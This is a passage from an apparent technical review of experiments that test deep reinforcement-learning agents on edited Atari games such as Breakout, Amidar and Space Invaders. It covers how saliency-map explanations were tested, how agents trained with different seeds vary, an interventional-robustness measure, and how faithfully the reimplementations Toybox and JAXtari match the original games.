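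The agent was therefore not choosing its position by looking for shelter, though it may still have benefited from shelter in the ordinary game. The shields always stand in the same places, so an agent could learn that certain positions are safe without learning that the shields make them safe. It would then keep using those positions after the shields had disappeared, much as the Breakout agents hit the ball to the same places whatever the layout. Alternatively, the agent may favour its positions only because they are good places to shoot from.

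Removing a shield also changes two things at once, because a shield can block the player's shots as well as the aliens'. Greydanus and colleagues noticed that their Space Invaders agent was sensitive to the area above the cannon, and suggested that this might help it tell whether it was protected or had a clear shot. Removing a shield makes a position more dangerous but better for firing, so even an agent that responded to both changes might stay where it was. If the concept under test is protection, this is a fat-hand intervention, as introduced earlier.

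Tosch and colleagues acknowledged that they had learned little from Space Invaders. In their version, an agent that picks its moves at random already does fairly well, so a trained agent has little need to shelter behind the shields. They also thought that the way they had programmed the aliens, to act partly at random and partly against the player, had made the agent's behaviour insensitive to what the aliens did. Toybox includes only the first level of the game. An agent that ignores the shields under these conditions may be unable to use them, or may never have had a reason to learn.

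Later tools can alter the shields in other ways. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe a variation for the original game that moves all three shields to the right by one or three pixels, which people often don't notice. This tests whether a tiny change to the scene disrupts an agent's play, but not whether the agent takes cover, since the shields protect it about as well as before. Delfosse and colleagues have not reported how agents respond to JAXtari's shield alterations, since they left Space Invaders out of the 15 games they used to evaluate agents. A more informative shield test would first make the aliens' fire heavy enough that a player who never takes cover soon dies. The experimenter would train agents in that game, confirm that they survive, and only then start removing shields.

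## Testing explanations drawn from saliency maps

Greydanus and colleagues relied on saliency maps when they suggested that their Space Invaders agent might check whether it has cover, and when they described a "tunneling mode" in Breakout. Many explanations of Atari agents come from such maps, but few researchers have tested these explanations by experiment. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox to test three. Their results bear on what the agents depend on and on whether saliency maps can reveal it, two questions that are easy to confuse.

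### Three ways to make a map

A Jacobian saliency map gives each pixel $x_i$ the value $|\partial f/\partial x_i|$, which measures how quickly a network output $f$ changes with that pixel's brightness. Greydanus and colleagues found these maps hard to interpret over whole games, partly because the pixel changes that most affect the output often don't resemble anything that occurs in the game.

They introduced the perturbation map as an alternative. It blurs one small patch at a time and measures the effect. For a patch centred on the point $(i,j)$, the altered image is

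$$I' = I \odot (1-M_{ij}) + A \odot M_{ij}$$

Here $I$ is the original image, $A$ is a blurred copy of it, and $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The mask $M_{ij}$ is largest at the centre of the patch and fades towards 0 around it, so only the patch becomes blurred. The saliency of the point is then

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac12\,\lVert \pi_u(I) - \pi_u(I')\rVert^2$$

where $\pi_u$ is the list of numbers, one per action, that the network turns into action probabilities. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this for every fifth pixel in each direction, and made a second map from the network's value estimate.

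To make an object map, a program hides whole objects instead of patches. It finds an enemy, for example, by comparing the screen with a stored picture of one, and then paints over it.

All three methods measure how sensitive the output is to part of the image, but people often infer much more from them. Greydanus and colleagues' Pong agent often won points with a shot that its opponent couldn't return. The researchers first thought that the agent lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. The saliency map showed that the agent was sensitive to its own paddle but not to the ball or much else. They concluded that it was exploiting the game's determinism by playing a precise series of moves.

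The same map has another possible explanation. This agent's network had a memory, and the method blurred only the current frame. The network might already have worked out the ball's course from earlier frames, in which case blurring the ball would have changed little. Delaying the ball or changing its course would have been a better test of whether the agent had memorized its moves.

Greydanus and colleagues checked their method in a case where they knew the answer. They added a strip of pixels to the top of the screen that encoded an expert agent's preferred move, and trained new agents to imitate the expert. They trained other agents with a strip of random values instead. The maps clearly distinguished the agents that relied on the strip from those that didn't. This is good evidence that perturbation maps can reveal a feature that matters a lot to an agent, but not that people can tell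 from a map what strategy the agent is following.

### Forty-six claims, three with further evidence

Atrey and colleagues surveyed 90 papers and found 46 claims about agents, from 11 papers, that relied on saliency maps. All 46 treated a salient region as something the agent was focusing on, and 40 went on to explain the agent's behaviour. Only three came with additional evidence:

- One team suspected that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorized positions, so they added a pellet next to its usual route. The agent left the pellet and carried on as in training.
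- The same team thought that a Space Invaders agent was biased towards shooting from the far left. When they inverted the aliens' triangular formation, it still shot from the left and failed to clear them.
- Another team suspected that an agent playing the submarine game Seaquest hadn't learned to surface for oxygen. They ran it several more times and found that it mostly died of suffocation.

The evidence supported all three claims, each of which described a weakness in the agent. It did not support the claims that the agent was aiming, planning or anticipating danger.

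The papers tested three of the 46 claims, or about 7 percent, but this figure depends heavily on one paper that contributed 17 of the claims. Counted by paper, the share is still low, with two of the 11 testing at least one claim.

Some claims would be hard to test as worded. One was that a Seaquest agent noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy, and Atrey and colleagues ask what could show this to be false. A more precise claim might be that the agent would make the same move if an experimenter replaced the diver with an enemy.

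### A template for claims

To make such claims testable, Atrey and colleagues recommend a standard form:

$$X \text{ is salient} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{the agent has learned } R, \text{ which results in } B$$

$X$ is a set of concepts visible on the screen, $R$ is the representation that the network has supposedly learned, and $B$ is a pattern of behaviour over many frames. In these terms, the claim about tunnelling is that the bricks are salient, so the agent has learned to identify a partly finished tunnel, which leads it to move the paddle to send the ball there.

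If the saliency reflects a learned concept of a tunnel, it should follow when an experimenter moves the tunnel, because the network doesn't change during the test. Atrey and colleagues therefore measured saliency before and after semantics-preserving interventions.

Researchers can't observe $R$ directly. If saliency doesn't follow the tunnel, the agent may not have learned the concept, or it may have learned it in a way that the map doesn't show. To distinguish between these possibilities, researchers also need to measure behaviour. Of the three case studies, only the one on Amidar's score did so.

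### Moving the tunnel

Atrey and colleagues began their Breakout study with a frame in which the gap in the brick wall was highly salient. They mirrored the bricks from left to right, then mirrored the ball and paddle as well. The same saliency pattern did not appear around the mirrored gap in either case. They also slid the wall sideways. The gap became less salient when the wall moved left and more salient when it moved right. The paddle was on the right, which might have explained the difference, so they repeated the test with the ball and paddle on the far left. The saliency still wasn't symmetrical.

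They concluded that saliency depended strongly on where the tunnel was, so the map was not good evidence that the agent had a general concept of a tunnel. This fits the Toybox tunnel test, where the PPO agents kept hitting the ball to the same places whatever the layout.

However, the evidence from the map is weaker than that from behaviour, because it comes from one agent and the prediction that saliency should stay nearly the same is strict. An agent could aim well at tunnels on both sides and still have a more sensitive output on one side, for instance because its preference between two moves is weaker there.

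### Changing the displayed score

In Amidar, the displayed score was often as salient as the player. This is surprising because the score doesn't affect where the enemies go or which segments remain. But Amidar is deterministic, so an agent that keeps to one route sees the same scores at the same points every time. The agent could therefore use the score to track how far along the route it is, much as the maze agents in *Bad Habits* used their location to identify which signal they had seen.

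Atrey and colleagues put this into their template: the score is salient, so the agent has learned to use it as a guide around the board and therefore follows similar paths in different games. They then changed the score in four ways. For each change, they recorded the agent's reward and the average saliency in a 25-by-15-pixel box around the score. They did this for the first 1,000 time steps of a game and averaged the results over 50 samples.

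The table gives the correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency, both relative to the original game. A correlation of 1 or −1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.

| Change to the score | Object map | Perturbation map | Jacobian map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | 0.149 |
| Replaced by a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
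| Fixed at a number from 0 to 200 | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Started at 3,000 and reduced by 1 to 20 at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Under all four changes, the agent earned a different reward than in the original game, typically because it died early. Atrey and colleagues note that the resets and random numbers in particular, which made the score jump around, degraded performance. But the saliency of the score stayed very close to its usual pattern under all four changes.

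Atrey and colleagues write that the object-map correlations range from 0.041 to 0.274 and that all but one were statistically insignificant. But in their full results, only the correlation for the fixed score was insignificant. The significance levels probably overstate the evidence, because they match a calculation that treats all 1,000 time steps as independent, and consecutive steps are very similar. The mistake doesn't undermine the main conclusion, because the correlations are weak whether or not they are significant. Even the largest in the table, 0.286, accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation.

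### What the agent did and what the map showed

The finding about the agent doesn't depend on saliency maps. When the experimenters changed a number that shouldn't affect the best move, the agent played worse. This is the clearest case in the Toybox experiments of an agent depending on an irrelevant cue, because the board and the enemies stayed the same.

Toybox may compute reward from changes in score, as the ALE does. If so, editing the score could have distorted the recorded reward as well as the display, and Atrey and colleagues don't explain how they prevented this. The early deaths suggest that the edits did affect the agent's play, because an error in recording reward couldn't cause them.

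It's less clear how the agent used the score. If it looked up its next move by score, a fixed score should have been at least as disruptive as one that jumped around, because the agent would have kept looking up the same entry. The jumps may have disrupted its play because the digits rarely change so often in ordinary games.

An agent's performance can change a lot while its saliency map stays nearly the same. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency doesn't determine behaviour, so nobody can work out the behaviour from the map. The map isn't necessarily wrong, because a Jacobian map measures how strongly the network's output responds to changes in a feature, not the output itself. For example, if an output depends on the brightness $x$ of one pixel as $f(x) = 3x$, the derivative is 3 at every brightness, so the map stays the same when the output changes.

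The saliency map marked the score as important, and changing the score did affect play. But the map couldn't show whether the agent was using the score as a guide, or which changes would harm play the most.

### Moving Amidar's enemies

While watching the maps, Atrey and colleagues had the impression that enemies near the player were more salient. Their third claim was that the agent had learned to identify nearby enemies and therefore avoided them. They first recorded 1,000 frames of ordinary play and compared each enemy's saliency with its distance from the player. Then they moved salient enemies closer or further away at each time step and measured saliency again.

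In the experiment, the correlations between distance and saliency with object maps ranged from −0.063 to 0.039 across the five enemies, and none was significant. In ordinary play, one enemy had a significant correlation of −0.275, meaning it was more salient when closer, and another had a weaker correlation in the opposite direction. Atrey and colleagues therefore overstate their result when they report no correlation in ordinary play.

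In the perturbation maps, which appear in an appendix, all five enemies were more salient when they were closer to the player during ordinary play. The correlations between distance and saliency were significant and ranged from −0.191 to −0.320. When the experimenters moved the enemies, four of the five correlations were no longer significant. Much of the original pattern may therefore have come from something else in ordinary play, such as where on the board the player tends to meet enemies.

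However, the experiment provided much less data on those four enemies than on the first, which was salient more often. Moving the first enemy closer raised its saliency slightly (correlation −0.126, $p = 0.01$), so the perturbation maps don't fully support the conclusion that distance has no effect.

Since this study measured only saliency, it can't show whether the agent avoids nearby enemies.

### How far the three studies reach

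Atrey and colleagues used A2C agents of a single design, trained with default settings. They call this choice arbitrary because they wanted to demonstrate a method. They picked their three claims after watching for behaviour that was unusual, interesting or popular. The studies therefore show that plausible readings of saliency maps can fail, but not how often. Atrey and colleagues didn't retest the claims in their survey, apart from the general idea of tunnelling, and most of those claims concerned other kinds of agent.

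They also warn that the method would work poorly for repeated interventions on recurrent agents, whose networks have a memory. An edit soon drops out of an A2C agent's four-frame input, but a recurrent agent could carry traces of every earlier edit into the next trial. Greydanus and colleagues' agents were recurrent, so the method is less useful for testing some of the best-known claims.

The score test, like the one with shifted bricks, doesn't need an editable game. The displayed score doesn't affect play, so an experimenter could paint new digits over it in the original Amidar and let the game continue.

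The template also assumes that an agent has learned something definite enough to explain. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes tests of a DQN agent on Amidar boards with fewer or no enemies, segments already filled, or the player moved. The agent's scores fell sharply, and it reacted too inconsistently for the researchers to explain its behaviour, so there may be no $R$ to find for an agent like this.

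### Later tests of saliency maps

Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, object that Atrey and colleagues relied on inspecting maps by eye to form and check hypotheses. This is only partly fair, since the two Amidar studies used numerical measures of saliency. Huber and colleagues tested the maps automatically, using five perturbation methods on DQN agents from four Atari games.

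One of Huber and colleagues' tests replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. A map that reflects what the network has learned should then change a lot. The maps from Greydanus and colleagues' method changed little when the test randomized the output layer, because the method's formula adds up changes across all actions. The problem largely disappeared when Huber and colleagues counted only the chosen action.

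Another test started with a fully obscured image and uncovered it a little at a time, beginning with the pixels the map ranked highest. If the ranking is right, the network's original output should return quickly. None of the five methods did well in every version of this test, and in some versions a random ranking beat them all.

Saliency maps may highlight the score in Amidar because the score is a good indicator of a state's value and the network uses it mainly to predict reward. SARFA, a method that tries to isolate what matters for the chosen action, never highlighted the score in the maps that Huber and colleagues looked at, while the other four methods regularly did. But this can't be the whole explanation for Atrey and colleagues' agent, because changing the score also made it play worse. In an A2C network, the policy and the value estimate typically share most of their layers, so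 a feature learned for one could easily disturb the other.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) reports another case of accurate but misleading maps, in Pong. The maps for PPO and DQN agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from a competent player. But when the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible, the agents did no better than random play. The opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that their vertical positions have a correlation above 0.99, so an agent can use the paddle to track the ball. Other agents that never received the opponent's position could play both versions, so the game was still playable without it. The maps correctly showed that the opponent's paddle mattered, but not that the agents couldn't play without seeing it. The experiment modified the original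 Pong, so the result doesn't depend on a reimplementation.

Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, offer a partial defence of saliency maps. They added up the saliency of each type of object over 50 images and compared groups of ten agents, which leaves less room for invented explanations than a single striking frame does. In Breakout, the bricks received about 60 percent of the saliency in DQN agents and in QR-DQN agents, which predict a range of possible returns, but only about 20 percent in A2C and PPO agents. When the researchers changed the colour of the bricks, the DQN and QR-DQN agents lost nearly all their reward at some points in training, while the A2C and PPO agents played about as well as before.

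Here the maps showed which agents would be vulnerable to a particular change, and an experiment confirmed it. The claim concerns only how much the agents depend on the look of the bricks, not whether they have a concept such as a tunnel. Beylier and colleagues also recoloured the displayed score, which had no measurable effect on any agent. This doesn't contradict the Amidar result, because a recoloured score still shows the right number.

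Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026), in *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, argue that nobody can verify an explanation of a system without independent knowledge of how it works, which researchers lack for trained networks. They therefore rebuilt the Atari console as a program that researchers can differentiate. Researchers can make a saliency map of the console itself, showing for example how the joystick affects the screen, and compare it with the console's known design. If a saliency method fails on the console, there is good reason to doubt it elsewhere. Success would be less informative, because a trained network may work very differently from a console. Maier and colleagues have not yet used their program to retest any claims about agents.

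## Whether agents trained the same way react alike to an intervention

Most of the tests described so far examined only one or two trained agents. A number called the random seed determines the random choices in training, such as the network's starting weights and the agent's exploratory moves, so two runs of the same algorithm with different seeds produce different networks. If one agent fails in an altered game, the cause may be the algorithm or a quirk the agent picked up in that particular run. The two Breakout agents that favoured different spots apparently picked up such quirks.

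### Variation within and between agents

*Let's Play Again* (Clary, Foley and colleagues, 2019) measured how much agents' scores vary in the original games. The team, which overlaps with the Toybox team, trained agents with A2C, ACKTR and PPO on five Atari games, using ten seeds for each combination of algorithm and game. Each agent then played its game 100 times.

In some groups, all ten agents had similar spreads of scores, but each agent's results varied widely. A researcher who watched each agent play only a few games could have mistaken this variation for a difference between agents. In one Space Invaders group, the agents did differ, since their scores formed two clusters only when the researchers pooled them. Each A2C agent on Q\*bert had two clusters of scores, and the agents' overall mean of 2,425 was among the scores they got least often.

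Scores can vary widely around the average even without separate clusters. One group of Breakout agents averaged 209 points with a standard error of 3.2. The standard error measures only how precisely the researchers know the mean. With 1,000 games in the group, it corresponds to a standard deviation of about 100 points, and the scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first wall.

An experimenter can account for variation within an agent by repeating the test, as Foley and colleagues did with 30 trials per condition. Accounting for variation between agents requires training more of them, which takes far more computation.

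Clary and colleagues also warn against choosing the best-scoring of several agents. Some of its lead is probably luck, and the choice favours agents whose scores vary a lot. A lucky agent will probably score lower in its next games even if the game is unaltered, so an intervention test could mistake the drop for an effect of the intervention. An experimenter who picks the best agent should therefore measure its score in the unaltered game again before comparing it with the score in the altered one.

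### Agents that play differently for similar scores

Scores can't show whether two agents play alike. Lin, Chiu and Wu (2021), in *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization*, tried to recognize Atari agents by their style of play. They used 20 agents per game, five trained with each of four algorithms, including DQN and Rainbow. Their program grouped similar screens and compared how often two agents chose each action on the screens they had in common. It then matched each new recording to the agent whose earlier play was most similar.

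The program picked the right agent 93.8 percent of the time in Breakout and 79.7 percent in Space Invaders, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. If agents from the same algorithm had been indistinguishable, the program could at best have identified the algorithm and guessed among its five agents, for an accuracy of 20 percent. Agents trained with the same algorithm but different seeds therefore behaved in recognizably different ways. The differences may be small, though, since a slight but consistent preference is enough to identify an agent.

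Agents that behave identically in the ordinary task can also react differently when someone changes it. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, showed this with a simulated taxi that has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They trained 100 networks to imitate the same optimal driver, changing only the seed. They then traced every state each network could reach and established that 82 of the networks behaved identically and always finished the five jobs.

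The researchers then gave more jobs to five networks that had behaved identically in the original task. With seven jobs, one network always succeeded, one succeeded 94 percent of the time, one 18 percent, and two never did. Their behaviour in the original task could not have predicted these differences, which is why researchers have to compare agents in the altered situation itself. The experiment doesn't show how often Atari agents diverge like this, because Gross and colleagues chose networks that ranked the importance of their inputs differently, and these networks learned by imitation instead of trial and error.

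### Interventional robustness

Avery and colleagues proposed a measure for that comparison called interventional robustness, which is a property of a training procedure rather than of a single agent. A procedure is robust if its agents take very similar actions in a state altered by an intervention, despite incidental differences in their training, such as the order of the training data or the particular exploratory moves.

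The score, $R$, is calculated for one altered state at a time:

1. Train $N$ agents in the same way, with different seeds.
2. Place each agent in the same altered state and sample one action from it.
3. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence of the agents' actions, a measure of how much a set of probability distributions differ.
4. Divide by $\log_2 N$, the largest value the divergence can take, and subtract the result from 1.

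In symbols, with $P_i$ as the distribution of agent $i$'s sampled action,

$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{\log_2 N}\left[H\!\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} P_i\right) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H(P_i)\right]$$

Here $H(P) = -\sum_a P(a)\log_2 P(a)$ is the entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. With only one sampled action per agent, each $P_i$ puts all its weight on that action, so its entropy is 0. The second term in the brackets is then 0, and $R$ depends only on how many agents chose each action.

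Suppose ten agents split evenly between moving left and moving right. The pooled distribution has an entropy of 1 bit. Since $\log_2 10$ is about 3.32, $R = 1 - 1/3.32$, or about 0.70. The table gives the result for other splits. These values illustrate the formula and are not experimental results.

| How ten agents divide among actions | $R$ |
|---|---|
| All ten agree | 1.00 |
| Nine against one | 0.86 |
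| Five against five | 0.70 |
| Three, three, two and two | 0.41 |
| Ten different actions | 0.00 |

A value of 0.70 sounds like fairly good agreement, but here it means that the agents are evenly divided between two opposite moves.

In many games, $R$ also can't reach the lower end of its scale. Breakout has only four actions, so the most even split of ten agents is three, three, two and two, and $R$ can't fall below about 0.41. Agents that choose actions at random would average about 0.47. The minimum is about 0.24 with the six actions usual in Space Invaders, and 0 with Amidar's ten. The same $R$ can therefore mean different things in different games, so reporting the value for random play alongside it would help.

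Averaging $R$ over states also loses information. If ten Breakout agents all choose the same action in half of the states and spread their choices as widely as possible in the other half, their average $R$ is about 0.70, the same as if they had split evenly between two actions in every state. The difference matters because the first pattern points to particular situations where the training procedure leaves the agent's action to chance.

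Sampling one action from each agent also mixes differences between agents with the randomness in each agent's choices. Ten copies of the same network, each choosing left or right with equal probability, would get an $R$ of about 0.72 on average, even though they are identical. This matters for algorithms such as A2C and PPO, whose agents normally sample their actions from a probability distribution. Comparing the probabilities directly would avoid the problem, since the bracketed expression is 0 whenever all the $P_i$ are the same.

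$R$ compares agents with each other, not with their own behaviour before the edit. If the agents already disagreed in the original state, a low $R$ afterwards may reflect that disagreement rather than the intervention. An experimenter also has to calculate $R$ for the unaltered state to find out what the edit did.

### Eight algorithms in three games

Avery and colleagues applied the measure to eight algorithms in Toybox's versions of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders, with ten agents for each algorithm. They used 30 states and dozens of interventions, and repeated the calculation at different stages of training.

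$R$ was high early in training, when the agents could barely play. They tended to repeat a default action whatever was on the screen, so they agreed with each other before and after any edit. $R$ fell as training went on, then partly recovered. Rainbow was a partial exception to this pattern. A plausible explanation is that agents first discover different partial solutions, then become more alike as they learn which moves are penalized in the game. $R$ can't confirm this because it measures only whether the agents' actions match.

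The link between score and $R$ was weak. A high score did not imply a high $R$, though Avery and colleagues had thought one might expect high-scoring agents to be robust. An algorithm can reliably train agents that play well but react differently from one another when someone moves an alien or a brick.

The early results also show that a high $R$ does not by itself mean the agents play well, since agents can agree because they all ignore the screen in the same way. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point about their own measure of agreement, which an algorithm could satisfy perfectly by producing the same constant policy every time. Interpreting $R$ therefore also requires a measure of how well the agents play.

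### Different actions, same strategy

Agents may also share a strategy and still choose different actions, as Avery and colleagues recognize. While a Breakout ball is moving up, one agent might move the paddle at once and another might wait half a second. $R$ counts this as disagreement, even though both agents would have time to catch the ball in the same place.

Even a single agent's preferred actions can change from one training update to the next. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, compared DQN-type agents on 15 Atari games with copies of themselves from one update earlier and found that the preferred action had changed in roughly 10 percent of states. In Pong, it still changed in about 5 percent of states per update late in training, when the agent's play was arguably perfect. Two agents from separate runs would probably not agree more closely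 than these successive copies of the same agent.

Part of the explanation is the small gap between the best and second-best Q-values, which may also have made the Amidar agents easy to disrupt. When Schaul and colleagues used a training method that widens these gaps, the preferred action changed less often. But they found that most changes were between buttons that do different things in the game. We therefore can't dismiss every disagreement as harmless, and a low $R$ doesn't show how much of the disagreement matters.

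A better comparison would follow each agent for a few seconds and record what it achieved. In the Breakout example, the experimenter could check whether each of ten agents caught the ball, and where the ball then hit the wall. This means running a behavioural requirement on every agent and comparing the results. It takes more work than sampling one action. The experimenter also has to decide in advance which outcomes count as the same, whereas $R$ can be calculated for any state without knowing anything about the game.

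### Training agents to agree

If small gaps between values cause much of the disagreement, ignoring those gaps should reduce it. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, tried this on Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man by rounding each network's Q-values to a fixed grid. For example, Q-values of 4.98 and 5.02 both round to 5, so agents that break ties the same way will choose the same action. The researchers trained 15 agents for each version of the method and compared their choices on recorded screens from expert play.

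Rounding increased agreement, but the agents scored low in Breakout, so they were partly agreeing on the wrong actions. Agreement and skill therefore have to be checked separately. When Eaton and colleagues combined rounding with regularization, a standard technique for restraining what a network learns, scores returned to about the usual level and the agents still agreed more than ordinary ones.

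Hussing and colleagues took a different approach with simulated robots. Each of their agents has two networks that estimate the value of an action. Where the two estimates disagree, the method makes the agent choose actions more randomly, which stops agents in separate runs from developing different habits early. Across 18 control tasks, the method reduced the divergence between runs about a hundredfold, with little loss of reward at suitable settings. In one task, a simulated cheetah trained the ordinary way set off with a small hop in one run, a walk in another and a medium hop in a third. With the new method, it set off with the same wide jump in all three runs.

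Hussing and colleagues' measure compares whole probability distributions, so agents that randomize in the same way count as identical. If agents become more random, the change could appear as a loss of agreement under $R$, because they are more likely to draw different actions. Hussing and colleagues also checked that the agents' movements had become more similar, so their result isn't just a product of the measure.

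Neither study tested agents in altered games. Hussing and colleagues measured agreement in the states that trained agents normally visit, and the taxi networks also agreed perfectly in such states. It is still unknown whether either method would make agents respond alike to a missing shield or a filled segment.

### How many agents a conclusion needs

The number of agents tested matters most for claims about an algorithm. One agent can serve as a counterexample to such a claim, but "PPO doesn't learn to exploit tunnels" also covers training runs that nobody has examined.

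A few training runs establish little about how often an algorithm produces agents with a certain skill. Suppose a share $p$ of runs does so, and the test always detects the skill. The chance that $n$ agents all lack it is then $(1-p)^n$. For two agents, this chance falls below 5 percent only when $p$ exceeds about 78 percent. The threshold is about 63 percent for three agents, 26 percent for ten, and 10 percent for thirty. So even if both Breakout agents had come from the same training procedure, their failure to exploit tunnels would have been compatible with most agents trained that way having the skill.

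Some of the earlier findings are more reliable than this suggests, because separately trained agents produced similar results. The best example is the collapse of Amidar agents in unfamiliar positions. All five of Wang and colleagues' DQN variants showed it, so it is unlikely to be specific to one network. There is no comparable evidence for details such as the habit of standing still when a distant segment is already filled.

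Small samples remain common. Delfosse and colleagues used three seeds per game in their tests of altered games. Their simulator should make larger samples practical, since a PPO agent can complete 100 million training steps on a single graphics processor in under an hour. At that speed, a researcher could train ten agents for one game in less than half a day and test them all on the same altered states.

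## Fidelity to the original game against control over it

Every Toybox and Intervenidar result concerns agents trained in a rewritten game. Anyone applying these results to agents trained in the ALE has to ask how closely the rewrites match the originals. Researchers have used several standards to judge this.

### Standards for a match

The strictest standard of fidelity is an identical machine state, meaning that the console's 128 bytes of memory hold the same values in both versions after any sequence of joystick moves. Emulators are designed to meet this standard, but reimplementations are not.

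*Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (Karten, Appapogu and Jin, 2026) instead requires the two versions to produce the same observations, rewards and endings at every step, for any random seed and any sequence of actions. The two programs may store the game differently internally.

A looser standard is that people can't tell the two versions apart. Researchers can also compare how trained agents perform in each version. They can check whether the algorithms rank in the same order, or they can check for learning parity, which means that agents learn the rewrite about as fast and as well as the original. If A2C, ACKTR and PPO average 100, 200 and 300 points in the original and 20, 40 and 60 in the rewrite, the rankings match but there is no learning parity.

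These comparisons all cover ordinary play, but researchers reimplement a game so that they can edit it. A reimplementation with identical output might still respond differently to an edit, because it may store the game's state differently. Copying the original faithfully can even prevent a test from working, as with Amidar's table of enemy positions.

### How closely Toybox matches

The Toybox group raised its standard for fidelity between its two papers. In 2018, Foley and colleagues thought it nearly impossible to match Atari physics "bug-for-bug", because so much of each game lies in hardware and lookup tables. They aimed for a game that people couldn't distinguish from the original, and showed two nearly identical Breakout screens from early in a game.

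Tosch and colleagues had asked Atari enthusiasts to play the games and comment, but a year later the same four researchers decided that this wasn't enough. People can solve problems that defeat a trained agent, and networks cope with kinds of noise that confuse people, so a difference that no player notices could still affect an agent.

An exact copy wasn't feasible without the games' source code. The games have no formal specifications, and the informal descriptions contain mistakes. For example, Atari's manual for Breakout mentions a row of bricks that doesn't exist. Inferring a complex program from its output alone is also extremely hard.

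Tosch and colleagues therefore compared how trained agents performed in Toybox and the ALE. For each game, they trained ten agents with each of A2C, ACKTR and PPO for 50 million steps and had every agent play 30 games. They judged that performance was similar enough in the two systems and that the rankings were roughly equivalent.

This is reasonable evidence for Breakout and Amidar, but not for Space Invaders. Toybox has only the first level of that game, while agents in the ALE go on to levels that vary considerably. The researchers acknowledged that the scores weren't comparable and plotted them on separate scales. Only the ranking of the three algorithms can be compared, and that is weak evidence, because their average scores would fall in the same order in two unrelated games one time in six by chance.

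The researchers also say that they tuned the games to produce comparable scores, which makes the match less informative. A developer who adjusts a game until the scores agree may end up with two errors that cancel out, such as a ball that is slightly too fast and a paddle that is slightly too wide. The scores would then match in ordinary play, but might not after an experimenter changes the ball's course.

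Known differences from the original games include flicker. The Atari console draws only some of a game's moving objects in each frame, so an enemy can be missing from a single frame of the original Amidar. Standard preprocessing hides much of this flicker by combining consecutive frames.

A more serious difference is that Toybox's Breakout and Space Invaders have random elements, whereas the original games are deterministic. An agent in Toybox therefore gains less from memorizing a sequence of moves. The Breakout agents that coped well with unfamiliar launch angles were trained in this less predictable version, and agents trained in the original might do worse.

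Toybox is also faster than the ALE. The table gives speeds on a laptop in thousands of frames per second. Gym is the Python interface most researchers use to run these games.

| Game | ALE alone | Toybox alone | ALE through Gym | Toybox through Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 52 | 230 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| Amidar | 61 | 250 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Space Invaders | 55 | 120 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

Without Gym, Toybox runs two to four times as fast as the ALE, but Gym slows both systems by about 95 percent. For researchers who use Gym, Toybox is about twice as fast as the ALE in Breakout and Amidar and a third faster in Space Invaders.

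### How JAXtari rebuilds and alters a game

JAXtari is named after JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code to run on graphics processors. Each of its 45 games is a function that stores nothing between calls. It takes the current state and an action, and returns the next state, an observation, the reward and a flag for whether the game has ended. The state includes everything needed to continue the game, even the key for its random numbers, so one processor can run thousands of copies at once.

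An experimenter can change the state between calls to this function, which allows the same one-off edits as Toybox. JAXtari has two systems for lasting changes. Internal modifications replace constants, images or rules before JAX compiles the game. Post-step modifications adjust the result after the game computes each step as usual.

Delfosse and colleagues show how to remove the monkeys from the game Kangaroo with either an internal or a post-step modification. The internal version replaces the function that controls the monkeys with one that does nothing. The post-step version keeps that function but clears the monkeys from the state after every step. The internal version runs faster because it becomes part of the compiled game. The post-step version doesn't require rewriting the game's rules, but a monkey could in principle appear and affect the player within a step, before the modification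 removes it.

Experimenters can combine modifications. Kangaroo's "no danger" setting, for instance, removes both the monkeys and a falling coconut. Another modification replaces the coconuts that monkeys throw with slightly larger fireballs. This changes both the image and the collisions, so if an agent's score dropped, experimenters couldn't tell which change had caused it.

JAXtari can give an agent either pixels or a list of the visible objects with properties such as position. With pixels, it runs on average about five times as many steps per second as the two fastest versions of the ALE that Delfosse and colleagues tested. They used different kinds of hardware for the two systems, running JAXtari on one graphics processor and the ALE on two server processors with 128 cores in total. Training a PPO agent for 100 million steps took an average of 32 minutes from pixels and 8 minutes from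 object lists.

Part of the gain comes from drawing less. Unlike the emulator, JAXtari can skip drawing most of the frames on which the agent doesn't act. It also shrinks the sprites (the small pictures of each object) in advance and draws each scene directly at 84 by 84 pixels, whereas the usual method draws the full picture and then shrinks it. The two methods may give slightly different pixels for the same game situation.

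The pictures can differ for legal reasons as well. JAXtari doesn't distribute Atari's artwork, so users without a licence can play with plain coloured rectangles. The rules stay the same, but an agent trained on the rectangles learns from different images than one trained on the original artwork.

### Checking the games with language models, people and agents

JAXtari's developers used four stages to check each game:

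1. A language-model agent reads the ALE's documentation and the original manuals, and writes a specification of the actions, objects, scoring and endings.
2. Another language-model agent compares the code with the specification. It looks for rules that the code lacks and for code that matches no rule.
3. People check the code for each rule. If the code does something undocumented, they play the original and the rewrite side by side to find out whether it belongs there.
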